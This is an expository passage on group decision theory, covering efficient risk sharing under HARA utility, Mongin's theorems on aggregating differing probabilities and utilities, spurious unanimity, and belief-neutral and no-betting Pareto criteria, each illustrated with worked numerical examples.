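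The companies can leave the division until later if each member's risk tolerance is a linear function of wealth, tᵢ(w) = cᵢ + sw, with the same slope s for everyone. Economists call utility functions with linear risk tolerance HARA, for hyperbolic absolute risk aversion, because absolute risk aversion is 1/(cᵢ + sw), whose graph is a hyperbola when s isn't zero. A slope of 0 gives exponential utility, 1 gives logarithmic utility and 2 gives square-root utility. Members may have different constants cᵢ, so some can be much more cautious than others.

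To see why a common slope is enough, add up the tolerances. If C is the sum of the constants, the group's tolerance is

t(x) = (c₁ + sx₁) + … + (cₙ + sxₙ) = C + sx.

The group's tolerance function does not depend on the weights. Since a tolerance function determines a utility function up to the choice of zero and unit, the group ranks gambles the same way whatever the weights.

The shares are also linear. Member i's part of an extra dollar is (cᵢ + sxᵢ)/(C + sx). Suppose this fraction is one quarter at some total. If the total rises by a dollar, the numerator grows by a quarter of s and the denominator by s, so the fraction is still one quarter. Each member therefore receives a constant fraction of every gain and loss, plus or minus a fixed payment. This lets the members divide each of several ventures separately, by the same fractions, and do as well as they would by dividing the total.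 Other groups generally have to divide the total, and one member's share of the profit on one stock may have to depend on how all the other stocks did.

The result assumes that the members' other wealth is certain or that they pool it. Partners often have uncertain salaries or home values that they can't pool, perhaps because they can't observe each other's income. Pratt and Zeckhauser show that members with exponential utility still act as a single expected-utility maximizer for gambles independent of that other wealth, but that members with other HARA utilities generally don't. If members disagree about probabilities, the result again holds in general only for exponential utility, which has constant risk tolerance.

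Pratt and Zeckhauser also prove the converse, that no other group of risk-averse members can always choose without deciding how to divide the payoff. Wilson had made partial progress, and Donald Wallace had reached the central result by a much longer argument in an unpublished 1974 thesis.

### A cautious partner and a bold one

Pratt and Zeckhauser illustrate the converse with one member whose utility is logarithmic and one whose utility is exponential. Suppose Lena has the logarithmic utility and Otto has the exponential one, with a risk tolerance of 10,000 dollars. Lena's risk tolerance equals her wealth, so the pair's risk tolerance is her wealth plus 10,000 dollars. The pair therefore tolerates more risk when Lena holds most of the money than when Otto does.

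Suppose the members must choose between a sure total of 60,000 dollars and a gamble with equal chances of paying 40,000 or 100,000 dollars. Here are two efficient ways to divide the gamble.

| | Division favouring Lena | Division favouring Otto |
|---|---|---|
| Lena gets (low / high total) | 29,300 / 79,300 | 10,000 / 53,300 |
| Otto gets (low / high total) | 10,700 / 20,700 | 30,000 / 46,700 |
| Lena's certainty equivalent | 48,200 | 23,100 |
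| Otto's certainty equivalent | 14,500 | 35,200 |
| Sum | 62,700 | 58,300 |

Under the first division, the pair would need a sure 62,700 dollars to make both members as well off as the gamble does, so the gamble is better than the sure 60,000. Under the second, they would need only 58,300, so the sure 60,000 is better. Which option is better for the pair therefore depends on who gets most of the money.

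On a graph with Lena's expected utility on one axis and Otto's on the other, each option has a Pareto frontier, the curve of the best combinations the pair can reach by varying how they divide the payoff. The gamble's frontier lies outside the sure total's frontier at one end and inside it at the other, so the two cross.

Pratt and Zeckhauser attribute the crossing to the shape of another curve on the same graph, which plots the two partners' utilities as the total grows and the weights stay fixed. For Lena and Otto, this curve bends. A gamble's expected utilities are an average of points on the curve, so they lie on a chord, away from the curve. A sure amount that gives both partners those same utilities must therefore correspond to different weights. Because the weights determine a frontier's slope, the frontiers of the gamble and the sure amount pass through the same point at different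 slopes. In a HARA group with a common slope of risk tolerance, these curves are straight lines, so the averages stay on them and the frontiers never cross.

### Accepting a lottery over rejected gambles

When frontiers cross, a group that needs everyone's consent to depart from the status quo can behave strangely. Suppose Lena has 10,000 dollars, and someone offers her and Otto a venture with an even chance of winning 300,000 dollars or losing 18,000. Lena can't bear a loss of 10,000, because her logarithmic utility falls without limit as her wealth approaches zero. Otto's exponential utility is bounded above, and no prize is large enough to make him accept an even chance of losing more than about 6,900. Together they can absorb a loss of less than 17,000, so they turn the venture down. They also turn down an offer that would cost them 100 dollars for certain.

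Now someone offers them a lottery with a 10% chance of the venture and a 90% chance of the 100-dollar loss. They can divide it like this.

| | Chance | Total | Lena | Otto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The venture succeeds | 5% | +300,000 | +280,000 | +20,000 |
| The venture fails | 5% | −18,000 | −6,000 | −12,000 |
| They only lose the 100 dollars | 90% | −100 | −1,100 | +1,000 |

This lottery is worth about 180 dollars to Lena and 130 to Otto, and both accept it. As a pair, they violate the independence axiom, because they rejected both of the lottery's parts.

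The lottery works because it creates a state in which Lena can pay Otto for the risk he runs. If they took the venture outright, she could pay him only if it succeeded, when he would already have plenty of money and little use for more. Pratt and Zeckhauser compare such groups to a couple who would each rather stay at home than go on the other's favourite holiday, but may both agree to toss a coin to choose between the two. Partners who can pay each other have no need of such a lottery if they form a HARA group with a common slope. For every other group, Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that some lottery of this kind exists from nearly every starting point.

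Suppose that whenever a member finds each of two independent gambles unattractive alone, that member finds them even less attractive together. If the members divide each gamble separately, the group will also reject together any two independent gambles that it would reject alone.

Lena and Otto can remove the inconsistency by fixing their weights in advance and using them for every division. They then have one utility function for the total, and they satisfy independence. But if they choose the weights that make their present holdings an efficient division, the pair takes the venture outright. That is as good for Lena as a sure gain of about 20,000 dollars and as bad for Otto as a sure loss of about 4,400. Fixed weights make the pair coherent only if Otto gives up his right to refuse. He might agree to this before knowing which ventures will come along, if he expects to gain from enough of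 the others. But once this venture arrives, he has a reason to back out, just as Tom did at the sushi restaurant.

### Members whose slopes differ

A group of people drawn at random is very unlikely to meet the condition of a common slope. Hara, Huang and Kuzmics (2007), in *Representative consumer's risk aversion and efficient risk-sharing rules*, cite an experimental study by Robert Barsky and colleagues that assumed each person's relative risk aversion, which is wealth divided by risk tolerance, to be constant. The median was about 7, but 5% of people had values of 33 or more and another 5% had values of 1.3 or less. Under that assumption the slope is one divided by relative risk aversion, so the first group had slopes of about 0.03 or less and the second had slopes of about 0.77 or more.

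Hara and colleagues analyze such a group when its weights are fixed. For example, one member might have logarithmic utility (slope 1) and another square-root utility (slope 2), with weights that give them equal shares of 20,000 dollars.

| Total wealth | Logarithmic member | Square-root member | Group's tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,200 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
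| 1,100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,100,000 |

The logarithmic member has most of the money when the total is small, and the square-root member has most of it when the total is large. As the group's wealth grows, its risk tolerance rises from 1.1 to 1.9 times that wealth, so the group behaves much like the logarithmic member when poor and like the square-root member when rich. In between, its utility function is neither logarithmic nor a square root.

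Hara and colleagues prove that this pattern is general when every member's tolerance is linear but the slopes differ. The group's slope is an average of the members' slopes, weighted by how much of an extra dollar each receives. As the total grows, more of each extra dollar goes to the members with steeper slopes, which raises the average. The group's tolerance therefore curves upwards even though each member's is a straight line. The member with the steepest slope gets a growing share of each extra dollar, the member with the flattest gets a shrinking share, and anyone in between gets a share that first grows and then shrinks.

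The insurance industry offers some indirect evidence on whether real groups share linearly. If insurers all had HARA utility with the same slope, they could share risks efficiently by each taking a fixed percentage of every claim. Borch observes that insurers also widely use other kinds of reinsurance, such as stop-loss cover, in which one company pays claims up to a limit and another pays the rest. Borch shows that a partner with logarithmic utility and one with exponential utility would choose something similar, because the logarithmic partner can't pay more than they have. But insurers may have other reasons for such contracts, so the contracts' popularity doesn't prove that insurers' slopes differ.

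Differences in how members' risk tolerance changes with wealth matter less when the stakes are small. A gamble over a few hundred dollars hardly changes the tolerance of someone who has $100,000. Members who have already agreed on who owns what can therefore treat their tolerances as constant, add them up and choose almost exactly as a single agent would. The differences cause serious difficulties when a single venture could make some members much richer or poorer.

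To show that a group divides its risks inefficiently, an observer needs to know something about the members' own attitudes to risk, unless some member's share falls as the total rises. Hara (2007), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Efficient Risk-Sharing Rules*, proves that any sharing rules under which every member's share rises with the total are efficient for some possible set of members. These members can be chosen so that the group has any given increasing, risk-averse utility function.

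## Members with different beliefs: why no joint probability and utility will do

Fixing weights on the members' utilities generally doesn't make a group an expected-utility maximizer when the members disagree about the odds, want different things and can't simply divide the outcome among themselves.

### A couple who disagree about a football match

Nadia and Tom are still choosing between the coast, the lake and the city. Their local team plays a cup final on Saturday. Nadia gives it an 80% chance of winning and Tom gives it 20%. Neither cares about the result, but they can make their holiday depend on it.

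| | Nadia | Tom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lake | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| City | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Hopeful plan: coast if the team wins, city if it loses | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Gloomy plan: city if the team wins, coast if it loses | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Under the hopeful plan, each of them expects to get their favourite holiday with an 80% chance. Both therefore prefer it to the lake.

Suppose the couple maximizes expected utility and respects Pareto indifference. As in Harsanyi's theorem, its value for an act must be a weighted sum of the two members' expected utilities, because that step of the proof never used the assumption that the members share beliefs. With equal weights, an act that gives x if the team wins and y if it loses is worth

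0.8u_N(x) + 0.2u_T(x) + 0.2u_N(y) + 0.8u_T(y),

where u_N and u_T are Nadia's and Tom's utilities. If the team wins, Nadia's utility counts four times as much as Tom's, and if it loses, Tom's counts four times as much as hers. The coast adds 8 after a win and the city only 2, while after a loss the coast adds 2 and the city 8. An expected-utility maximizer has one utility function for both states. Its probabilities can shrink or stretch those utilities in a state but can't reverse their order, so no probability and utility function fit this couple.

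Changing the weights doesn't help. If Nadia's weight is a and Tom's is b, the ratio between them is 4a to b after a win and a to 4b after a loss. As long as both weights are positive, the first ratio is sixteen times the second.

The conflict is clearer with a prize that only one of them cares about, such as a spa day for Nadia. Nadia is indifferent between getting it if the team wins and entering a lottery with an 80% chance of it. Tom is indifferent too, so the couple must be. The couple must therefore either give the team an 80% chance of winning or place no value on the spa day. By the same argument, with a fishing trip that only Tom cares about, the couple must either give the team a 20% chance or place no value on the trip. It can't assign both probabilities, so it must place no value on at least one of the prizes.

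The obvious compromise is to average the probabilities and add up the utilities. The coast and the city are then worth 10 each, so the hopeful plan is worth 10 at any probability, and the couple goes to the lake, which is worth 12. It has overruled a preference that Nadia and Tom share. Mongin and Pivato describe this as a clash between ex ante and ex post standards. By the members' own expectations before the match, the hopeful plan is better. By the utilities they will actually have afterwards, the lake has the higher total whoever wins. Groups can meet both standards when the odds are known, but generally not when each member has their own probabilities. (Agreement like Nadia and Tom's, which rests on conflicting beliefs and conflicting aims, is called spurious unanimity.)

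### The proof for any number of members

In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin gives a short algebraic proof. Let pᵢ(s) be member i's probability of state s and uᵢ their utility function, and let p₀ and u₀ be the group's. We can set all of these utility functions to zero at any one outcome z, since this only fixes the zero points of the scales.

1. By Pareto indifference, the group's expected utility for every act is a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, with weights a₁, …, aₙ.
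2. Apply this to acts that give the same outcome in every state. The result is u₀ = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ.
3. Apply it to acts that give some outcome x in state s and z in all other states. The result is p₀(s)u₀(x) = a₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + … + aₙpₙ(s)uₙ(x).
4. Replace u₀ in step 3 with the sum from step 2 and collect the terms:
 a₁[p₀(s) − p₁(s)]u₁(x) + … + aₙ[p₀(s) − pₙ(s)]uₙ(x) = 0.
5. This holds for every outcome x. If the members' utilities are independent, meaning that nobody's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant, the coefficients must all be zero. So aᵢ[p₀(s) − pᵢ(s)] = 0 for every member and every state.

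Every member with a nonzero weight therefore has the same probabilities as the group. If no two members have the same beliefs, only one member can have a nonzero weight, and the group's utilities are that member's as well. If several members share beliefs, the group can adopt those beliefs and add up those members' utilities, but it has to ignore everyone else.

Mongin also proves a counterpart to this result. If the members' probability functions are independent, every member with a nonzero weight has the group's utility function or its exact reverse, up to scale and zero point.

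### Dictatorship and outright impossibility

Mongin calls a member a probability dictator if the group has that member's probabilities, a utility dictator if it has that member's utilities, and an overall dictator if it has both. An inverse utility dictator is a member whose utilities the group reverses, so that the group likes best what that member likes least. These terms describe how the group's preferences compare with a member's, and don't imply that the member has any power.

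Which of these cases arises depends on the Pareto condition.

| Condition on the group | If utilities are independent | If probabilities are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Probability dictator | Utility dictator or inverse utility dictator |
| Pareto weak preference, or weak Pareto | Probability dictator | Utility dictator |
| Strict or strong Pareto | Impossible unless all members have the same probabilities | Impossible unless every two members' utilities are the same or exactly opposed, up to scale |

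When the members' utilities and probabilities are both independent, the group can satisfy the weaker conditions only if one member is an overall dictator (or, under Pareto indifference, an inverse dictator), and it cannot satisfy the strict or strong conditions at all. For a group of two, these results hold whenever the members' probabilities differ and neither utility function is a rescaled or reversed copy of the other.

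Copying one member gives the group coherent preferences, but it can violate strict Pareto. If the couple copies Nadia, who doesn't mind whether Tom gets his fishing trip, the couple is indifferent too. But Tom wants the trip, so strict Pareto requires the couple to prefer that he gets it. In the algebra, strong Pareto makes every weight positive, and step 5 then requires everyone to have the same probabilities.

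### How the published theorems differ

The earliest of these theorems, in Hylland and Zeckhauser's *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs* (1979), is about procedures that derive a group's probabilities from the members' probabilities alone and its utilities from the members' utilities alone. The group must adopt any belief that all the members share, and its choices must be Pareto optimal. Only a procedure that takes the group's beliefs from a dictator can meet these requirements. The procedure that sent Nadia and Tom to the lake also aggregates separately, since it averages their probabilities and adds their utilities.

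This result leaves open whether a group could do better by mixing the two tasks, for example by giving more weight to the beliefs of members with more at stake. Mongin's theorems settle this question because they cover every probability and utility function that a fixed set of members with fixed preferences could adopt, however the group arrives at them.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish had already proved a two-person version in 1989, in a setting where an act can give a lottery with known odds in each state, as the spa-day argument requires. Savage's framework has no such lotteries. Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* proves the theorem there and relies on Savage's assumption that events can be divided into ever less likely pieces. The later proof, set out above, uses lotteries again and so also covers problems with only a few possible states.

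In *Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, Chambers and Hayashi (2006) trace the conflict to two of Savage's axioms, P3 and P4, and argue that each is incompatible with strong Pareto on its own. P3 requires an agent to rank outcomes the same way whatever event occurs. A couple that adds up expected utilities violates P3 by preferring the coast to the city after a win and the city to the coast after a loss. P4 requires an agent who would rather bet on one event than another to do so whatever the prize. The same couple would rather bet on a win if the prize is Nadia's spa day and on a loss if the prize is Tom's fishing trip, so we can't say which result it thinks more likely.

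### What the proof needs

The problem arises only when members disagree about both probabilities and utilities. If they agree on probabilities, the group can add up their utilities as Harsanyi described, and if they agree on utilities, it can average their probabilities, as the two walkers did before the forecast.

In larger groups, independence is a stronger requirement than mere difference. Suppose Ada joins Nadia and Tom. Her utility for every outcome is the sum of theirs, and she gives the team only a 5% chance. Give Nadia a weight of 1, Tom 7 and Ada 14. The weighted sums are:

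- If the team wins: 0.8u_N + 1.4u_T + 0.7(u_N + u_T) = 1.5u_N + 2.1u_T.
- If the team loses: 0.2u_N + 5.6u_T + 13.3(u_N + u_T) = 13.5u_N + 18.9u_T.

The expression for a loss is nine times the expression for a win, so the three can act as one expected-utility maximizer that gives the team a 10% chance of winning and has the utility function 5u_N + 7u_T. All the weights are positive, so the group satisfies strong Pareto, and nobody is a dictator of any kind. Mongin had noted that such solutions can exist when independence fails. But if Ada also wanted something for herself that Nadia and Tom didn't care about, the three utility functions would be independent and the solution would disappear. The weights also have to fit the members' beliefs, so the group can't choose them freely on grounds of fairness.

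The proof also needs a rich set of acts. If the five options in the first table were the only ones, Nadia and Tom could as a couple give the team a 75% chance of winning and count Nadia's utility three times as much as Tom's. The hopeful plan would be worth 25, the lake 24 and the gloomy plan 15, which is how they both rank the three. They disagree about every other pair, so the couple's ranking respects unanimity without copying either person's. This no longer holds if the options also include a spa day for Nadia if the team wins and a lottery that gives her a 78% chance of a spa day. Nadia prefers the bet on the team and Tom doesn't care, but the couple prefers the lottery because it gives the team only a 75% chance. A group that faces only a few kinds of choice may therefore never run into the conflict.

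Finally, the theorem assumes that the group's utilities do not vary with the state. If they can vary, the theorem fails, because the group can maximize a positively weighted sum of its members' expected utilities, which satisfies every Pareto condition. But the group's choices then no longer determine its probabilities.

### Groups that meet a lower standard

*Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber, 2015) tests whether a group could respect all its members by meeting a weaker standard than expected utility. The agents may violate the sure-thing principle, but their preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and they obey the independence axiom for lotteries with known odds. They also respect dominance, so they never rank an act below another that gives no better outcome in any state.

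Zuber proves that if the members and the group are all of this kind, each member has some private concern, and the group respects strong Pareto, then all members must be expected-utility maximizers with the same beliefs. The group must then also be an expected-utility maximizer, and its utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

The example of Nadia and Tom shows why dropping the sure-thing principle achieves so little. With equal weights, the couple is indifferent between the coast and the city, so whoever wins the match, it considers the holiday under the hopeful plan as good as the one under the gloomy plan. By dominance, it must be indifferent between the two plans, but Nadia and Tom both prefer the hopeful one by 8 to 2. This argument doesn't depend on the couple's probabilities, so the conflict remains even if the couple has unusual ones or none. If the weights are unequal,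 the same argument works with any two outcomes, or lotteries over outcomes, that the couple finds equally good but Nadia and Tom disagree about.

Members who dislike uncertainty create a similar problem even when they have the same beliefs. Suppose Nadia and Tom both think any probability of either winning is possible, and judge each act by its lowest expected utility. The hopeful plan is then worth 0 to each, because each might end up on the other's favourite holiday. Both prefer a guest house worth 3 to each. But if the couple adds their utilities for each outcome and then applies the same worst-case rule, the hopeful plan is worth 10 and the guest house 6, so the couple ranks the hopeful plan higher.

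Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2007), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, give a similar example. They also prove, for a wide class of such preferences, that under the Pareto condition and given enough diversity, a member who isn't neutral toward uncertainty either is a dictator or has no weight. A member is neutral if a mixture of two acts they find equally good is always just as good to them.

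Gajdos and colleagues also consider what the group would have to give up to include everyone. It could add up the members' valuations of each act, which makes the guest house worth 6 and the hopeful plan 0. This respects Nadia and Tom's shared preference but violates dominance, since the hopeful plan gives a higher total whoever wins. Someone designing a group would have to explain why it should reject an act it considers better in every state.

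A group could also decline to rank some acts. In 2016 Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos, Brian Hill and Jean-Marc Tallon studied agents who each have one utility function and a set of probabilities. Such an agent finds one act at least as good as another only if the first act's expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. They proved that under Pareto weak preference, when each member has a private concern, the group's set must lie inside the set of each member who has positive weight.

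This helps if the members' probabilities are vague enough. If Nadia's probabilities for a win run from 60% to 90% and Tom's from 30% to 70%, the couple can use the range from 60% to 70% and give weight to both members. It can also settle on 65% and become an expected-utility maximizer, although neither member is one. But if the members' ranges don't overlap, as with precise beliefs of 80% and 20%, a group of this kind has to ignore somebody, however many acts it leaves unranked. The couple could still rank only the pairs of acts they agree on, but that ranking combines Nadia's probabilities with her utilities and Tom's with his, and it isn't based on any single utility function.

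Overlap is no longer enough if the group must also respect its members' doubts. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, consider the rule that if no member finds X at least as good as Y, the group doesn't either. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare the status quo, worth 0 to both, with a reform. In one state the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other the payoffs are reversed. Both consider any probability from 20% to 80% plausible for each state. Ann doesn't find the status quo at least as good, because the reform is worth 10 to her if her good state has an 80% chance. Neither does Bob, because the reform is worth 10 to him if that chance is 20%. Under the rule, the pair then can't find the status quo at least as good, although the reform's total is −40 in both states. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when each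 member has a private concern, a group can follow this rule only if it gives weight solely to members who share one precise probability function, or takes its utilities from a single member.

Members may also regard some of their probabilities as more plausible than others. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, represents this with a penalty c(p), which is zero for the most plausible probabilities and larger for less plausible ones. An agent finds f at least as good as g if, for every p, the expected utility of f plus c(p) is at least the expected utility of g. Such an agent can leave acts unranked and can even have intransitive preferences, so this is a very lenient standard for a group. Yet Nakamura proves that Pareto weak preference, together with private concerns, requires

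c₀(p) ≥ aᵢcᵢ(p)

for every member i and every p. The group must have a zero penalty for some probability, and every member with positive weight must then have a zero penalty for it too. If Nadia considers 51% the single most plausible chance of a win and Tom considers 49% the most plausible, the couple has to ignore one of them, even if both take a wide range of other probabilities seriously.

The theorems apply equally to a difference in belief of two percentage points and one of sixty, but ignoring them does much less harm in practice when the difference is small. Suppose Nadia's probability is 51%, Tom's is 49%, and all their utilities lie between 0 and 10. They still both prefer the hopeful plan to the gloomy one, but only by 5.1 to 4.9. If the couple averages their probabilities and adds their utilities with equal weights, they will never overrule a shared preference when each of them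 expects to gain more than 0.2. With probabilities of 80% and 20%, the same procedure treats the two plans as equally good even though each member expects to gain 6 from choosing the hopeful one.

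## Deciding whether a unanimous preference should bind the group

Nadia and Tom can average their probabilities and add up their utilities only if the couple may ignore their shared preference for the hopeful plan. So whether a group with conflicting beliefs can act as one agent depends partly on which unanimous preferences it must respect.

### The case against spurious unanimity

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, first written in 1997), Mongin argues that a group need not respect a unanimous preference that rests on conflicting beliefs and values. In his main example, an international organization offers a poor, traditional country a free bridge to a richer, fast-modernizing neighbour. Some of the country's people consider the old way of life backward and expect foreign goods and techniques to replace it. The others value the old way of life and expect the bridge to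 bring a little convenience without threatening it. Everyone wants the bridge, but whichever forecast is right, one group won't get what it hoped for. Mongin concludes that the organization can't use this agreement to justify building the bridge.

The general recipe needs one event E, two outcomes c and d, and two acts. Act f gives c if E happens and d if it doesn't, and act g does the reverse. For a member who gives E probability p, the gain from choosing f over g is

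(2p − 1)[u(c) − u(d)].

Both factors are positive for a member who thinks E more likely than not and prefers c, and both are negative for a member who thinks E less likely than not and prefers d. The product is positive in either case, so both members prefer f. The hopeful and gloomy plans are an example, where E is a win and the outcomes are the coast and the city. Nadia's gain is 0.6 × 10 and Tom's is (−0.6) × (−10), so each gains 6.

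Mongin's argument has three premises:

1. The group needs reasons for ranking one option above another.
2. The mere fact that members prefer an option is not such a reason.
3. The group's reasons must come only from the members' preferences and the members' own reasons for them.

So only the members' reasons can give the group a reason for a preference. For expected-utility maximizers, those reasons are their probabilities and utilities. If the members' reasons conflict, the group has no reason to adopt either the shared preference or its opposite.

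The second premise is the easiest to doubt. Mongin supports it by pointing out that people can prefer things that are bad for them, such as smoking, or form a preference without considering all the consequences. But someone might reply that a person's considered preference about their own life is itself a reason to follow it, whatever the person's reasons for holding it.

The argument also applies when there is no uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor better off. Cynics want only the first effect and sentimentalists only the second, but both think the bridge is worthwhile on balance. Mongin holds that this agreement doesn't bind the group either, though by that standard many ordinary political compromises wouldn't bind anyone.

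Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, object only to agreements that depend on conflicting beliefs. If Alice likes apples and Bob likes bananas, nobody has a reason to object to their swapping fruit. But if Ann and Bill bet on oil prices because Ann is certain that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel next year and Bill is certain that it won't, one of them is wrong. This narrower objection is easier to defend, and it still covers the agreements that lead to the impossibility theorems.

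Such agreements are possible even when members' beliefs differ only slightly. Suppose Nadia gives the team an 80% chance of winning and Tom gives it 60%. Both expect a win, so the recipe doesn't work with the match alone. But suppose they also have a spinner that both think has a 70% chance of landing on red, whatever happens in the match. Nadia gives "the team wins and the spinner lands on red" a 56% chance, and Tom gives it 42%. They now disagree about whether this event is more likely than not, so both will prefer going to the coast if it happens and the city if it doesn't to the reverse plan. In Savage's theory, events can always be divided finely enough to do this. Mongin shows that any two members with different beliefs who rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways have infinitely many spurious agreements.

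### The case for respecting every agreement

In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) imagines two investors who want to bet against each other only because their beliefs differ. Both know this, and the bet harms nobody else. Duffie sees little philosophical justification for stopping them and finds the Pareto condition more persuasive than any principle that would forbid the bet.

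Refusing to follow a unanimous preference leaves the members worse off by their own estimates. Someone who sends Nadia and Tom to the lake overrules both of them without being able to say which one is mistaken. Duffie also worries about people with unusual opinions. An investor who thinks a market is in a bubble can act on that view only by trading with people who disagree.

Duffie also argues that beliefs are as personal as tastes, and that choices alone can't separate the two. Suppose Tom shared Nadia's 80% probability of a win but cared a quarter as much about his holiday after a win and four times as much after a loss. He would rank every act as he does now, because 0.8 × ¼ = 0.2 and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. With these state-dependent utilities, he and Nadia wouldn't disagree about the odds, and their agreement on the hopeful plan wouldn't be spurious. A trader who seems to be betting may likewise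 be hedging a risk that nobody else can see. Duffie doubts that regulators could tell the difference.

Each of these points has a reply. On measurement, Gilboa and colleagues note that we can ask people what they believe as well as watch what they choose. We also ask experts for probabilities, but not for what our tastes should be. On consent, Mongin distinguishes between what people decide and what they prefer. A unanimous vote can make a decision democratically legitimate even if the voters' preferences differ, so a group may have to carry out its members' decision without sharing their preference.

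The consent argument is also weaker when somebody chooses for other people. Gilboa and colleagues would find it troubling if a pension fund justified low returns by citing its own unusually optimistic beliefs, since its members have only delegated their decisions to it. Consent therefore seems a good reason to let two adults bet their own money, but a much weaker reason for a fund or committee to adopt a preference that depends on conflicting beliefs.

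### Two ways to screen agreements

A group could respect some of these agreements and not others. Under the no-betting Pareto test of Gilboa and colleagues, an option f is better than g only if everyone affected by the change prefers f given their own beliefs. There must also be a single belief under which they would all prefer f, though no member needs to actually hold it.

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) proposes a different test for cases where a planner knows that some members' beliefs are distorted but not whose. The planner takes each weighted average of the members' beliefs in turn and uses it to calculate every member's expected utility. An arrangement is belief-neutral inefficient if, under each of these beliefs, some alternative would make at least one member better off and none worse off. It is belief-neutral efficient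 if no such alternative exists under any of them. A second version uses fixed weights on the members' utilities and compares the weighted totals of two arrangements under each belief.

Brunnermeier and colleagues illustrate their test with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about what filled a pillow. Joe thought the chance that it was natural down was 90%, and Bob thought it was 10%. They had to cut the pillow open to find out. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would spend $50 replacing the pillow. Each expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35 dollars.

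If both men assigned the same probability p to natural down, Joe would expect to gain 150p − 100 dollars and Bob 50 − 150p. Joe would want the bet only if p were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3. No shared belief would make both want the bet, so it fails the no-betting test. Not betting also fails, because both men prefer to bet, so the test doesn't rank the two options.

The bet is belief-neutral inefficient. The $100 only changes hands, so the two men together lose $50 whatever is in the pillow. By Joe's belief, both would do better if Bob gave him $80 and they left the pillow alone. For every other weighted average of their beliefs, some payment would also leave both men better off than the bet.

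An insurance contract can pass both tests even when beliefs differ. Suppose Rosa sells umbrellas and Sam sells ice cream. Rosa gives a wet summer a 40% chance and Sam gives it 60%, so each thinks a bad summer for their own business is more likely than a good one. Each person's utility is the square root of their income in thousands of dollars. Under the contract, whoever has the good summer pays the other $24,000.

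| | Rosa, wet / dry | Sam, wet / dry | Expected utility of each, by own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 64 / 16 | 16 / 64 | 5.60 |
| Payment of $24,000 | 40 / 40 | 40 / 40 | 6.32 |
| Payment of $32,000 | 32 / 48 | 48 / 32 | 6.42 |

If both thought a wet summer had a 50% chance, each would have an expected utility of 6 without a contract, so both would still want the $24,000 contract. The contract therefore passes the no-betting test. It is also belief-neutral efficient because it removes all the risk, while having no contract is belief-neutral inefficient. With equal weights, the contract raises total utility from 12 to about 12.65 in either kind of summer.

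In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014) propose a stricter test, which requires every member to gain according to every member's belief. The contract fails this test because Sam does not gain from it according to Rosa's belief. She believes he has a 60% chance of a good summer, which makes going without the contract worth 6.4 to him.

By their own beliefs, Rosa and Sam would both prefer to raise the payment to $32,000, but the extra $8,000 is a pure bet. With a shared probability of 50%, the larger contract gives each an expected utility of about 6.29, less than the 6.32 they get from their current contract, and no other shared belief makes both want the change. But if they have no contract and go straight to the larger one, it passes the no-betting test, because 6.29 is more than the 6 each gets without a contract. So the test's result depends on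 whether they sign in one step or two, although the larger contract is belief-neutral inefficient in either case.

*Regulation based on differences in beliefs* gives a more general reason to expect such oddities. It considers a regulator who never objects to trades between people with identical beliefs. If the regulator allows each of several unrelated trades of this kind, the regulator must also allow them together, and if two unrelated trades are allowed together, each must be allowed alone. The only policy that meets all these conditions is to allow everything. Someone who wants to screen trades could reject the requirement that trades allowed separately also be allowed together. For example, two investors who expect oil prices to rise may start one venture, and two who expect them to fall may start another. There may be no single belief that justifies both ventures, so together they can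 reveal a mistake that neither reveals alone.

The no-betting test also depends on which states the group lists. Suppose we add a state in which the pillow is full of banknotes that would make both men rich. Joe and Bob consider this impossible, but a belief that gives it a high probability would justify cutting the pillow open, so their bet now passes the test. The belief-neutral test avoids this problem because every average of their beliefs also gives the new state zero probability. Gilboa and colleagues accept the problem because they want to be cautious. If some members are wrong, they may all be wrong, even about what they agree on. Gilboa and Samuelson later argued in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may also be too narrow for members who aren't Bayesian.

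The belief-neutral test can also be inconclusive. Brunnermeier and colleagues change the story so that Bob thinks there is a 90% chance that the pillow contains poison, and removing a poisonous pillow is worth $100 to society. The expected total value of cutting the pillow open is then −$35 under Joe's belief and +$85 under Bob's. The planner can't rank the options without deciding whose belief is closer to the truth.

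Nadia and Tom's hopeful plan fails the no-betting test against the lake. Nadia would prefer the plan only if the chance of a win were above 60%, and Tom only if it were below 40%, so no shared belief would make both prefer it. If they shared a belief between those figures, both would prefer the lake. The belief-neutral test with equal weights also favours the lake, by 12 to 10. A couple that accepts either verdict can go to the lake without thinking it has failed to respect its members. Some rules for combining beliefs and utilities restrict the Pareto condition in this way.

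### When members agree on the odds and are still wrong

Restricting the Pareto condition to members who agree about the relevant probabilities doesn't make it safe. Mongin shows this with an urn of many black balls and a few white ones, say 10%. Two members each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then tells an observer whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even (zero or two) or odd (one).

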